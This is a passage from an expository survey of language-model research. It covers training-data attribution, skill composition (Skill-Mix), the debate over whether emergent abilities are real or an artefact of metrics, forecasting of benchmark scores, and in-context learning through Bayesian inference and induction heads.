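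A transformer could in principle encode any n-gram model. But *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that when the probabilities in such a model are arbitrary, plain counting estimates them better than transformers do. Transformers apparently learn some other kinds of pattern more easily than a table of unrelated counts.

### Tracing answers to documents

A network that doesn't behave like a table of counts might still assemble its answers from particular documents. The simplest way to look for those documents is to search the training text for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool, built on Infini-gram, that does this for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For one model, the tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens and highlights long, unusual stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the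 data.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition. One line of its solution, which calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, appears verbatim in the data from its later training. The line wasn't new, but the model didn't necessarily copy it, since anyone who does the calculation in standard notation will write much the same line. The match also doesn't show where the model got the idea of using the calculation at that point in the problem. Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting such matches as causal.

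Word-for-word search can also miss a real source, so finding no match is weak evidence that a text is original. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, the tool's score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points below that of a rival method.

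A more informative approach is to estimate how the answer would change if a document had not been in the training data. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The exact method would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. They instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving a document slightly more weight in training:

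influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability of its answer, and L is its loss on document x. Each ∇ is a gradient, which lists how much a quantity changes with each weight. H describes how the training loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would shift. The score is positive if that shift would make the answer more probable.

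For 7 billion weights, H would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, so Ruis and colleagues had to approximate it. They treated the layers as independent and left attention out. As a check, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

They then ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A factual question might ask for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation. The results for the two kinds of question were very different.

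| | Factual questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 7B model | 55% | 7.4% |
| Answer found in the 500 most influential documents, 35B model | 30% | 0% |
| Same documents influence different questions | Mostly not | Often, if the questions need the same procedure |

For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the 100 most influential documents included code or formulas showing how to calculate a slope. A general formula doesn't contain the answer for a particular pair of points, so the model must have used the numbers in the question. This counts against the idea that the model retrieves answers, but it fits the learned-distribution reading well, because the method came from text.

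The main weakness is that 5 million documents are only a small sample of the pretraining data, so the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample that do contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents containing them were not among the most influential. That is a good reply for sums this simple, though it provides little evidence about harder reasoning.

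Ruis and colleagues also left fine-tuning data out of their analysis. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to fine-tuning and found that mathematics examples helped with programming and vice versa, especially hard mathematics problems and easy programming tasks. Shared wording is unlikely to explain much of this, since a proof and a short program have few phrases in common.

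### Combinations that nobody wrote down

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a counting argument to claim that models must go beyond the combinations of skills in their training text. Suppose there are 1,000 basic language skills, such as using a metaphor or working out what a pronoun refers to. There are then about 8 × 10^12 ways to pick five of them. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens holds about 100 billion passages of 50 tokens. If each passage showed one set of five skills, the corpus would cover about 1 percent of the sets. A model that could handle even a tenth of the sets would have to handle many it had never seen.

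The argument depends on how many skills a passage contains. A passage that shows ten skills includes 252 sets of five, and a corpus full of such passages could cover most of the 8 × 10^12 possible sets. Larger sets avoid this problem. With 10,000 skills taken eight at a time, there are more than 10^27 sets, far too many for any corpus to cover.

Arora and Goyal's theory of emergent abilities also gives a reason to expect models to handle unseen combinations of skills. They assume that each piece of text requires a random set of skills, and that a model's errors on comprehension questions about the text track its excess loss, the part above the entropy of the text. Because the skills are randomly mixed, a small number of errors can't greatly reduce competence on most skills, or on most combinations of them. When the excess loss halves, which takes roughly a tenfold increase in scale, the theory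 guarantees about the same competence on pairs of skills as the model had on single skills before. Another halving extends this to sets of four.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, turned the idea into a test in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. The model gets a random topic and k random skills, with definitions and examples, and must write a sensible passage that shows all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. One task asked for a passage about duelling that used a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and a fact of everyday physics. In GPT-4's passage, the duellist called his victory as certain as an object's fall to the ground and blamed any possible defeat on uneven terrain.

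The scores below are the share of combinations on which the best of three attempts got full marks from GPT-4. The stricter version leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the passage mentions by name.

| Model | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harsher version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
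| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

With 101 skills there are only 79 million sets of five, or 7.9 billion once the topic is included, so the number of combinations isn't enough to prove that GPT-4's were new. Yu and colleagues instead estimated how often a combination would turn up in RedPajama, a public corpus. After they removed the common skills, the average skill appeared in at most 1.44 percent of sentences and the average topic in at most 0.22 percent, and the corpus had at most 50 billion sentences. The expected number of occurrences of a given combination of five skills and a topic is then at most

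0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 5 × 10^10 ≈ 0.07

At most about 7 percent of combinations would therefore appear in the corpus, while GPT-4 got full marks on 12 percent. Even if it succeeded on every combination in the corpus, over a third of its successes must have been on new combinations. For six skills, the expected number is about 0.001 and GPT-4 scored 8 percent, so nearly all of its successes would be on new combinations.

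This calculation assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. It also uses RedPajama in place of GPT-4's training data, which is secret. GPT-4 graded its own answers, although its grades differed from the human graders' average by less than the human graders differed from one another. Small errors from these sources could change the conclusion for five skills, but it would take much larger ones to change the conclusion for six.

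Models also seem able to learn from examples how to combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on passages that combined one, two or three skills. The model's scores then rose on sets of four and five skills, including sets of skills held back from the fine-tuning. Training only on single-skill passages didn't help with sets of four or five.

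One could object that recombining skills is still statistical learning. Arora and Goyal would hardly disagree, since they describe their theory as simple and statistical, and it predicts competence only on text like the training text. Skill-Mix therefore gives no reason to reject the learned-distribution reading. It does refute the idea that models can only reproduce combinations they have seen, but the surface reading also allows new combinations, since even a table of pair counts can produce new sentences. A model might complete many Skill-Mix tasks by joining a stock metaphor to a stock fallacy and adding a few words about sewing. The limit of k − 1 sentences makes this harder, because at least one sentence has to show two skills, but no task is built so that following familiar word patterns gives a wrong answer.

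## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores

In Arora and Goyal's theory, competence improves steadily as a model's loss falls. But on some tests, scores stay at the level of guessing while models grow tenfold or more, then rise steeply. One interpretation is that the model must be doing something new that gradually accumulating text statistics couldn't produce. Another is that the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests, so there is nothing new to explain. The shape of the score curve isn't enough evidence for either conclusion.

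### Flat, then steep

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, define an ability as emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. They gathered dozens of examples from published results. Many come from few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. A model counts as lacking the ability if it does no better than chance.

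One of their curves shows scores on an arithmetic test that mixes three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes a later survey's scores of 1 percent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 percent with 13 billion and 80 percent with 175 billion.

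Another example is MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects such as law, history and mathematics. In three families of models, those with about 10 billion parameters or fewer averaged no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters did substantially better. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, only the largest model in the Gopher family, with 280 billion parameters, beat chance, by more than 20 points.

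The flat part of such a curve can mislead people. Even with 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without any such change, once it had 540 billion parameters.

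These results seemed to show something new because the loss had no such jumps. A bigger model with only slightly better statistics should get only slightly better scores. Wei and colleagues compare the pattern to a phase transition, like water freezing, in which a small change in one quantity reorganises the whole system. They also suggest that a task requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with roughly that many layers, so a shallower network would fail whatever else it had learned. They offer this for some tasks, not as a general explanation, and they think there are few compelling explanations of the jumps.

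The number of parameters alone doesn't determine when a jump happens, however. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, perhaps because of better training data or differences in design. Fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to help only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to work with 11 billion.

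### Steady progress under an all-or-nothing score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. They start with a simplified family of networks in which the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, where α is negative

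The probability of the right token is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. Suppose the task is addition, the answer has five digits with one token each, and the model gets credit only if all five are right. If errors on different digits are independent, the probability of a correct answer is p^5. The expected number of wrong digits is 5(1 − p).

| Probability that each token is right | Exact answers, p^5 | Expected wrong digits out of five |
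|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first row and the second, the model goes from two or three wrong digits to one, and its exact-match score rises tenfold. Someone who saw only the middle column might well conclude that the ability to add had appeared between the two models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digit errors aren't really independent, since one missed carry can spoil several digits at once. But treating them as independent still reproduces the general shape of the published curves.

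Even so, p^5 is a smooth function and is never zero when p is above zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point to test sets too small to register low scores. If each token is right with probability 0.3, the model gets about one answer in 400 exactly right. It would then score zero on a 100-question test 78 percent of the time, making a weak ability look absent.

Large gaps between model sizes can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. The GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next largest, and without results from models in between, readers can't tell whether scores rose gradually or jumped.

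Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of threshold. They usually give full credit if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option, and no credit otherwise. On a question with two options, a model that raises the probability of the right one from 49 to 51 percent therefore raises its score from 0 to 1.

### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 and its fine-tuned relatives, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring. Under exact match, performance on longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test problems, every model scored above chance even under exact match. As predicted, exact-match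 scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to it.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported jumps. In a list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, only four of the suite's 39 preferred metrics produced jumps, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. That share would be less striking if most tests used those two metrics anyway. A more direct check is to rescore the same outputs, which they did for LaMDA with the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The jumps LaMDA had shown under multiple-choice grade disappeared.

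The survey also raises a selection problem. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 families of models. That makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and some would probably show a jump by chance.

Researchers have also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, it rose sharply at a certain size. Similarly, transformers that classified handwritten characters improved steadily on single images, but appeared to gain an ability suddenly when they had to get several images in a row right to earn any credit. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created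 any particular jump in a language model.

The explanation is convincing for exact-match tasks, and Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of it, warning that exact match can hide steady gains on long answers. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also found that the loss on the right answer was already improving in models that scored at chance. But they objected that jumps also occur on classification tests, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues can reply that multiple-choice grade is itself a threshold. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if each question flipped from wrong to right at a different model size, the average would rise gradually. A jump in the average requires many questions to flip at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

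Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the emergent abilities previously reported in language models may be a mirage. They don't claim that language models can't have such abilities, so some jumps could still persist under a smoother metric.

### Jumps that persist under smoother metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so models with the same loss scored about the same whether they had reached it with more parameters or more text.

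On eight of their twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, and only then began to improve. Du and colleagues measure loss with natural logarithms, so this is about 3.2 bits per token. A threshold in loss also produces a threshold in size. If the amount of text is fixed and the loss follows

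L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

then an ability that requires a loss below η appears at about N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the right option, which has no cut-off. It also stayed flat until the loss fell to the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but this was misleading because a model can halve its score by learning to hedge, without knowing any answers. A model that puts all its confidence on a random option out of four averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. On these two benchmarks, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 before the loss reached the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could also come from this kind of hedging, although LaMDA's tasks were different.

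The shared threshold doesn't explain why scores jump there. Du and colleagues suspect that the four late tests are simply harder. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole reason, because the reading test RACE has a similar format and improved from the start. The value of 2.2 has no general significance, since loss depends on the corpus and on how a model splits text into tokens. The pattern still fits the learned-distribution reading well, because performance depended on how closely a model had approximated its training text and hardly at all on its size.

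In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) also found that scores on MMLU and a test of common sense still jumped under a probability-based metric. Their main experiment used saved versions of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They tested each version with few-shot prompts, then fine-tuned it on examples of the task and tested it again. After fine-tuning, the jump began in weaker models, and using more examples moved it further. At the same pretraining loss, the shift was the same for all three sizes.

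So a model can score at chance on few-shot prompts and still be close to doing the task. In some runs a few hundred examples were enough to move it above chance, which seems too few to teach school mathematics or 57 subjects from nothing. Snell and colleagues are more cautious. They leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model already had or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused later. (Lu and colleagues have a related explanation, that larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt.)

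### The same training, different results

Most scaling curves have only one training run at each size, because large models are expensive to train. To see what a curve would look like with many more runs, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the networks on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data.

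At many network sizes, the results had two peaks because some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew. If this share is 30, 45 and 60 percent at three successive sizes, the average improves by similar amounts at each step, but the most common result switches from failure to success at the third size. A researcher who trained only one network per size could see a sharp jump, repeated failure or even a success followed by a failure at a larger size, depending on the random seeds.

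This complicates both sides of the argument over metrics. The difference between two runs can be real and large. To check that exact-match scoring wasn't producing the two peaks, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the peaks remained. But the size at which someone observes a jump may be well above the size at which networks can first learn the task.

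For MMLU, training many large models from scratch would have cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5 percent of the mixture was MMLU, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10 percent, the smaller models split into a group scoring near zero and a group scoring 25 percent or above. Above 20 percent, all of them scored at roughly the level of guessing or higher. The larger model needed much less MMLU data to reach that level.

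The groups were still visible in the loss on the right answers, and in some mixtures they were visible only there, not in accuracy. Across runs, the loss on the general training text had a single peak, so the runs were not simply better or worse overall. However, much of this jump consists of learning to answer with one of the options, so it is little evidence of knowledge of law or history. Also, a network with a reset layer isn't quite the same as an independently trained one.

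In another experiment that bears directly on the learned-distribution reading, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". A network could learn to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English speakers do, or to move whichever auxiliary comes first. For "The dog that can swim will bark", the first rule correctly begins the question with "Will", while the second begins it with "Can". The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, and only the test sentences distinguished them.

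In a mixture where 90 percent of the other sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 percent on the test and some scored zero. The networks were the same size and trained on the same kind of text, but different seeds led to opposite rules. This is evidence against the learned-distribution reading as a complete explanation. A network could approximate the training text well with either rule, so the starting weights or the order of the examples must have determined which one it learned.

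Michaelov and colleagues found that networks trained from different random seeds agreed closely, but they tested ordinary sentences, where the training text strongly constrains the predictions. Seeds can matter much more when the training text is consistent with several answers. How often this happens in large models is unclear, because a web-scale corpus rules out many answers that a small artificial one doesn't.

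The addition experiment also had a transition that gradual changes in the odds can't explain. Networks with one layer added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never succeeded on the longer ones, however wide the networks were. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. That fits the suggestion by Wei and colleagues that a task may require a minimum depth, although Zhao and colleagues also found a threshold for width. Abrupt changes also occur in small models, since small networks trained on modular addition, or clock arithmetic, can go from failing new problems to solving them long after they have fitted their training examples.

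### Forecasting the scores

If a jump seemed unpredictable only because of bad metrics, better methods ought to predict it. They now do in some cases, but multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the answer to a question is B. A small model gives B 30 percent and A 28 percent, with the rest on C and D, and gets the question right. A larger model gives B 38 percent but A 42 percent, and gets it wrong. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but also a lower score. Forecasting the score requires forecasting how the probability spreads over all the options, which the smooth loss curves don't measure directly.

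Scores near chance are also too noisy to extrapolate. If a model knows the answers to 1 percent of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, it should score 25.75 percent, which is 0.75 points above chance. On a test with 1,000 questions, luck typically moves the score by 1.4 points, enough to hide such an early sign of an ability. Extrapolation is harder still because, as Zhao and colleagues found, two runs with the same budget can end up in different groups.

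Once scores are clearly above chance, forecasting works better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted their accuracy Q on twelve benchmarks to

−log Q = A/C^α

where C is the training computation and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled accuracy so that chance counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. They fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2 percentage points. It was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points.

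This formula has the same form as the one in the argument about five-digit answers. In the simplified model of Schaeffer and colleagues, p^5 equals exp(−5(N/c)^α), so the negative logarithm of accuracy is again a power law, with size in place of computation. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of size is nearly flat at first, then steep, then nearly flat again. The resemblance supports the idea that many benchmark scores improve along predictable curves that merely look abrupt on some graphs. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that were at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores varied too much, so their formula predicts how an ability grows after it has appeared but not when it will appear.

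Snell and colleagues did predict the onset. They described the score as flat until the loss falls to some value E, and as rising in a straight line after that. They then measured how E changed with the number of fine-tuning examples D, and fitted

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

Here C is a constant, and D can be as small as the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. Extending the curve to that value of D gives a prediction for a model without fine-tuning. Using only the 3-billion-parameter models, nearly all of which were still at or near chance, they predicted the onset on four benchmarks to within 0.1 units of loss. This took 4.3 times less computation than the onset required on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only about 2 times less on the other two benchmarks. For APPS, a hard programming test on which the largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16 percent of the problems, they predicted an onset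 at about 325 billion parameters. This prediction can't be checked because no Llama 2 model of that size exists.

These are short distances. OpenAI reported forecasting GPT-4's score on a programming test from models trained with 1,000 times less computation, but those smaller models already had some success on the test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) also cites a 2025 finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably.

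Patel and colleagues tried to get more information from models that still fail. They gave each model a worked solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and measured how well it predicted each token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has been given the steps before them. They used combinations of these measurements to rank 18 reasoning models on benchmarks not used to fit the combinations. The average rank correlation with the models' true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on general web text. When they extrapolated scores over an 18-fold increase in training computation, their method had roughly half the error of the alternatives.

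The low correlation for loss is consistent with the results of Du and colleagues, who compared models with the same design and training text, whereas Patel and colleagues compared models from six families with different kinds of further training. Loss on ordinary text evidently predicts ability well within one family but poorly across many. Patel and colleagues' success with worked solutions also suggests that the models were improving before their final scores rose, although it doesn't identify what they were learning.

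### What a jump is evidence of

People who call an ability emergent may mean that nobody predicted it, that it appeared abruptly, or that it depends on a new mechanism inside the network. Wei and colleagues focus on the first two. Krakauer and colleagues object that these have little to do with what other sciences mean by emergence. They would reserve the word for cases where a system has reorganised so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict its behaviour.

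Krakauer and colleagues use a fluid as an example. One could describe water by the position and momentum of every molecule, but a few quantities such as mass and pressure are enough to predict how it flows. The simpler description works because the details of individual molecules no longer matter, and this doesn't require any sudden change. For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal quantities that explain its behaviour without reference to individual weights. For instance, if a network adds by keeping track of digits and carries, one could predict its answers from those alone. Krakauer and colleagues think the evidence for such mechanisms in language models is suggestive but incomplete, and that test scores alone can't provide that evidence.

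The three meanings often don't apply to the same case. The OpenLLaMA models' scores on MMLU began to rise fairly abruptly, but Snell and colleagues predicted the rise from weaker models. The image networks of Schaeffer and colleagues gained an "ability" abruptly because of a chosen cut-off, and showed no sign of a new mechanism. A new mechanism can also develop gradually, as when a network relies on it for a growing share of problems.

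Sometimes an abrupt change does coincide with reorganisation inside the network. Krakauer and colleagues describe unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on an image network, in which a change in the loss curve coincided with a change in the statistical structure of the weights. This is better evidence of reorganisation than a jump in a score, because the researchers examined the weights themselves.

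Krakauer and colleagues also argue that claims of emergence weaken as the training text contains more information about the world. Text full of worked sums, for example, may in effect program a model to add. They note that a program may work only once its last piece is in place, so performance can leap when training supplies that piece. On their view, the leap doesn't make the ability emergent. The leap is also compatible with the learned-distribution reading.

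Steady improvement isn't good evidence that a network has learned only surface patterns in text, either. Imagine two networks whose scores on three-digit addition rise steadily from 0 to 80 percent as they get bigger. One memorizes more sums from its training text, while the other carries digits and makes fewer mistakes. Both could produce the same curve. Schaeffer and colleagues counted errors instead of requiring an exact match and showed that GPT-3's arithmetic had improved gradually, but their result doesn't establish whether GPT-3 was memorizing sums or calculating them. Steady improvement can even hide sudden changes, because scores on a benchmark that covers a thousand skills will rise smoothly if a network acquires each skill abruptly at a different size.

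A plain table of counts can produce a sudden jump. Suppose a test consists of sentences like "The keys that Anna left on the table", half with "key" and half with "keys", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are", and the corpus contains all the relevant sequences many times. A table that uses the previous six words doesn't include the noun that determines the verb, so it gets about half the answers right. A table that uses seven words includes the noun and gets nearly all of them right. The improvement is abrupt, and no smoother metric would remove it, even though the larger table still only counts which words follow which.

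## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Many of the tests on which larger models suddenly improved showed the model a few solved problems before the one it had to answer. The larger models may have learned arithmetic or law, or they may just have become better at in-context learning, which means doing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights.

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". On its own, "Marie Curie was" could continue with "a physicist" or "born in Warsaw". After the two examples, GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish", although the prompt doesn't contain the word "nationality".

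GPT-3 made in-context learning famous. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters and tested them with only an instruction, with one example, and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the largest model scored 64.3 percent with no examples, 68.0 percent with one and 71.2 percent with many. The last score was higher than those of models fine-tuned for the quiz that also had to answer from memory. Examples often helped larger models more than smaller ones.

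A few solved trivia questions can't teach a model the answers to other trivia questions. The seven-point gain on TriviaQA therefore probably came from showing the model what kind of answer to give. In other tests, the prompt does supply new information, such as the definition of a made-up word that the model then has to use. Brown and colleagues left open whether models learn new tasks from the examples or recognise tasks from their training, and much of the later research is about that question.

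### Inferring which task it is

Xie and colleagues explain in-context learning as Bayesian inference, which means raising or lowering the probability of each hypothesis according to how well it predicts the evidence. Most documents have one subject and style throughout. A model can better predict the next sentence of a biography if it has worked out from the earlier sentences that the text is a biography. A model that has learned to do this can also work out from a few examples which task a prompt is about.

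Suppose the odds that a text pairs names with nationalities are 1 to 99 before any examples, and each example is ten times as likely if the text does this as if it doesn't. Each example then multiplies the odds by ten, as long as the examples are independent of each other once the task is fixed.

| Examples | Odds for the task | Probability of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
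| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 99 | 99% |

The model's prediction combines these probabilities with what it would write under each hypothesis, or "concept":

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts. The second factor, shown in the table, explains how a model picks a task. The first factor is the ability to do the task, which the account assumes. If the examples are addition problems, Bayesian inference can explain how a model comes to assign a 91 percent probability to addition, but not how it gets 42 from 17 + 25.

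One difficulty is that prompts don't look much like ordinary documents. A biography, for example, rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that with enough examples the prediction still becomes as good as it can be, provided each example carries enough information about the task to outweigh these jumps.

They tested this on an artificial corpus of 1,000 documents, each generated from one of five concepts. Networks trained on it did better when prompts had more examples and when the examples were longer. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, so it seems to depend on training that requires telling concepts apart. It also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, which suggests that these networks could only recognise tasks from their training. However, *The Mystery of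 In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work in which transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor and still coped with kinds of function absent from their training.

The artificial corpus also produced a result that the learned-distribution reading doesn't explain. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, had almost the same loss on held-out text, 1.33 and 1.35. With 64 examples in the prompt, the transformer got 81 percent of answers right and the LSTM got 96 percent. Prompts are unusual enough that two networks can respond to them differently even when they predict the training text about equally well, so the explanation has to include the network's design.

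Jiang (2023), in *A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, extends the Bayesian account to languages in general. People write a message to convey some intention, and a useful message usually leaves little doubt about which one. Jiang calls the remaining doubt ε, so a message with an ε of 0.1 leaves at most a 10 percent chance that the writer meant something else. If a model has learned the distribution of text perfectly, its predictions after m examples differ from those of a writer who has the right intention by at most

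ε₀^(m+2)

where ε₀ is the largest ε among the instruction, the examples and the new question. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. The exact rule is a little too optimistic. If two intentions are equally likely at first and each of two examples leaves a 10 percent chance of the wrong one, Bayes' rule leaves 1.2 percent after both, not the 1 percent that Jiang's multiplication gives. But the doubt does shrink quickly.

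Jiang checked the theory by training a small transformer on invented languages with six intentions and 18 letters. In the ambiguous languages, adding more messages with the same intention brought the model's predictions closer to the true distribution. In the unambiguous language, the predictions were close from the start and extra messages made little difference, as the theory predicts.

If Jiang is right, this theory bears on Bender and Koller's octopus argument, because a perfect predictor of text would reply as if it had inferred the writer's intention, even though it had received only the expressions. Bender and Koller could answer that the model has inferred which replies go with a message and still has no access to the coconut or the bear. The theory also requires a perfect predictor. Jiang acknowledges that the results don't apply to small models and suggests that abilities emerge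 once a model is close enough to the true distribution, but the theory doesn't predict how close the model must be.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the Bayesian account to full-sized language models. It treats examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's activations as two ways to shift the probability of a concept.

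### Finding an earlier match and copying what followed

Bayesian inference describes what a model's predictions should be, but not how a network computes them. The best-understood mechanism is the induction head. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer. An induction head relies on the output of another head in an earlier layer. Suppose a story begins "Captain Zorvel ordered tea" and later reaches the word "Captain" again. If each word is one token, the steps are as follows.

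1. At every position, the earlier head adds information about the preceding token. The vector at "Zorvel" now records that "Captain" came just before it.
2. At the second "Captain", the induction head computes a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "Captain". The match is at "Zorvel".
3. The induction head copies information from that position and raises the probability that the next token is "Zorvel".

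This works for any pair of tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice and checking which heads help to predict the repetition. No table of counts from the training text could predict the repetition, because the sequence isn't in that text.

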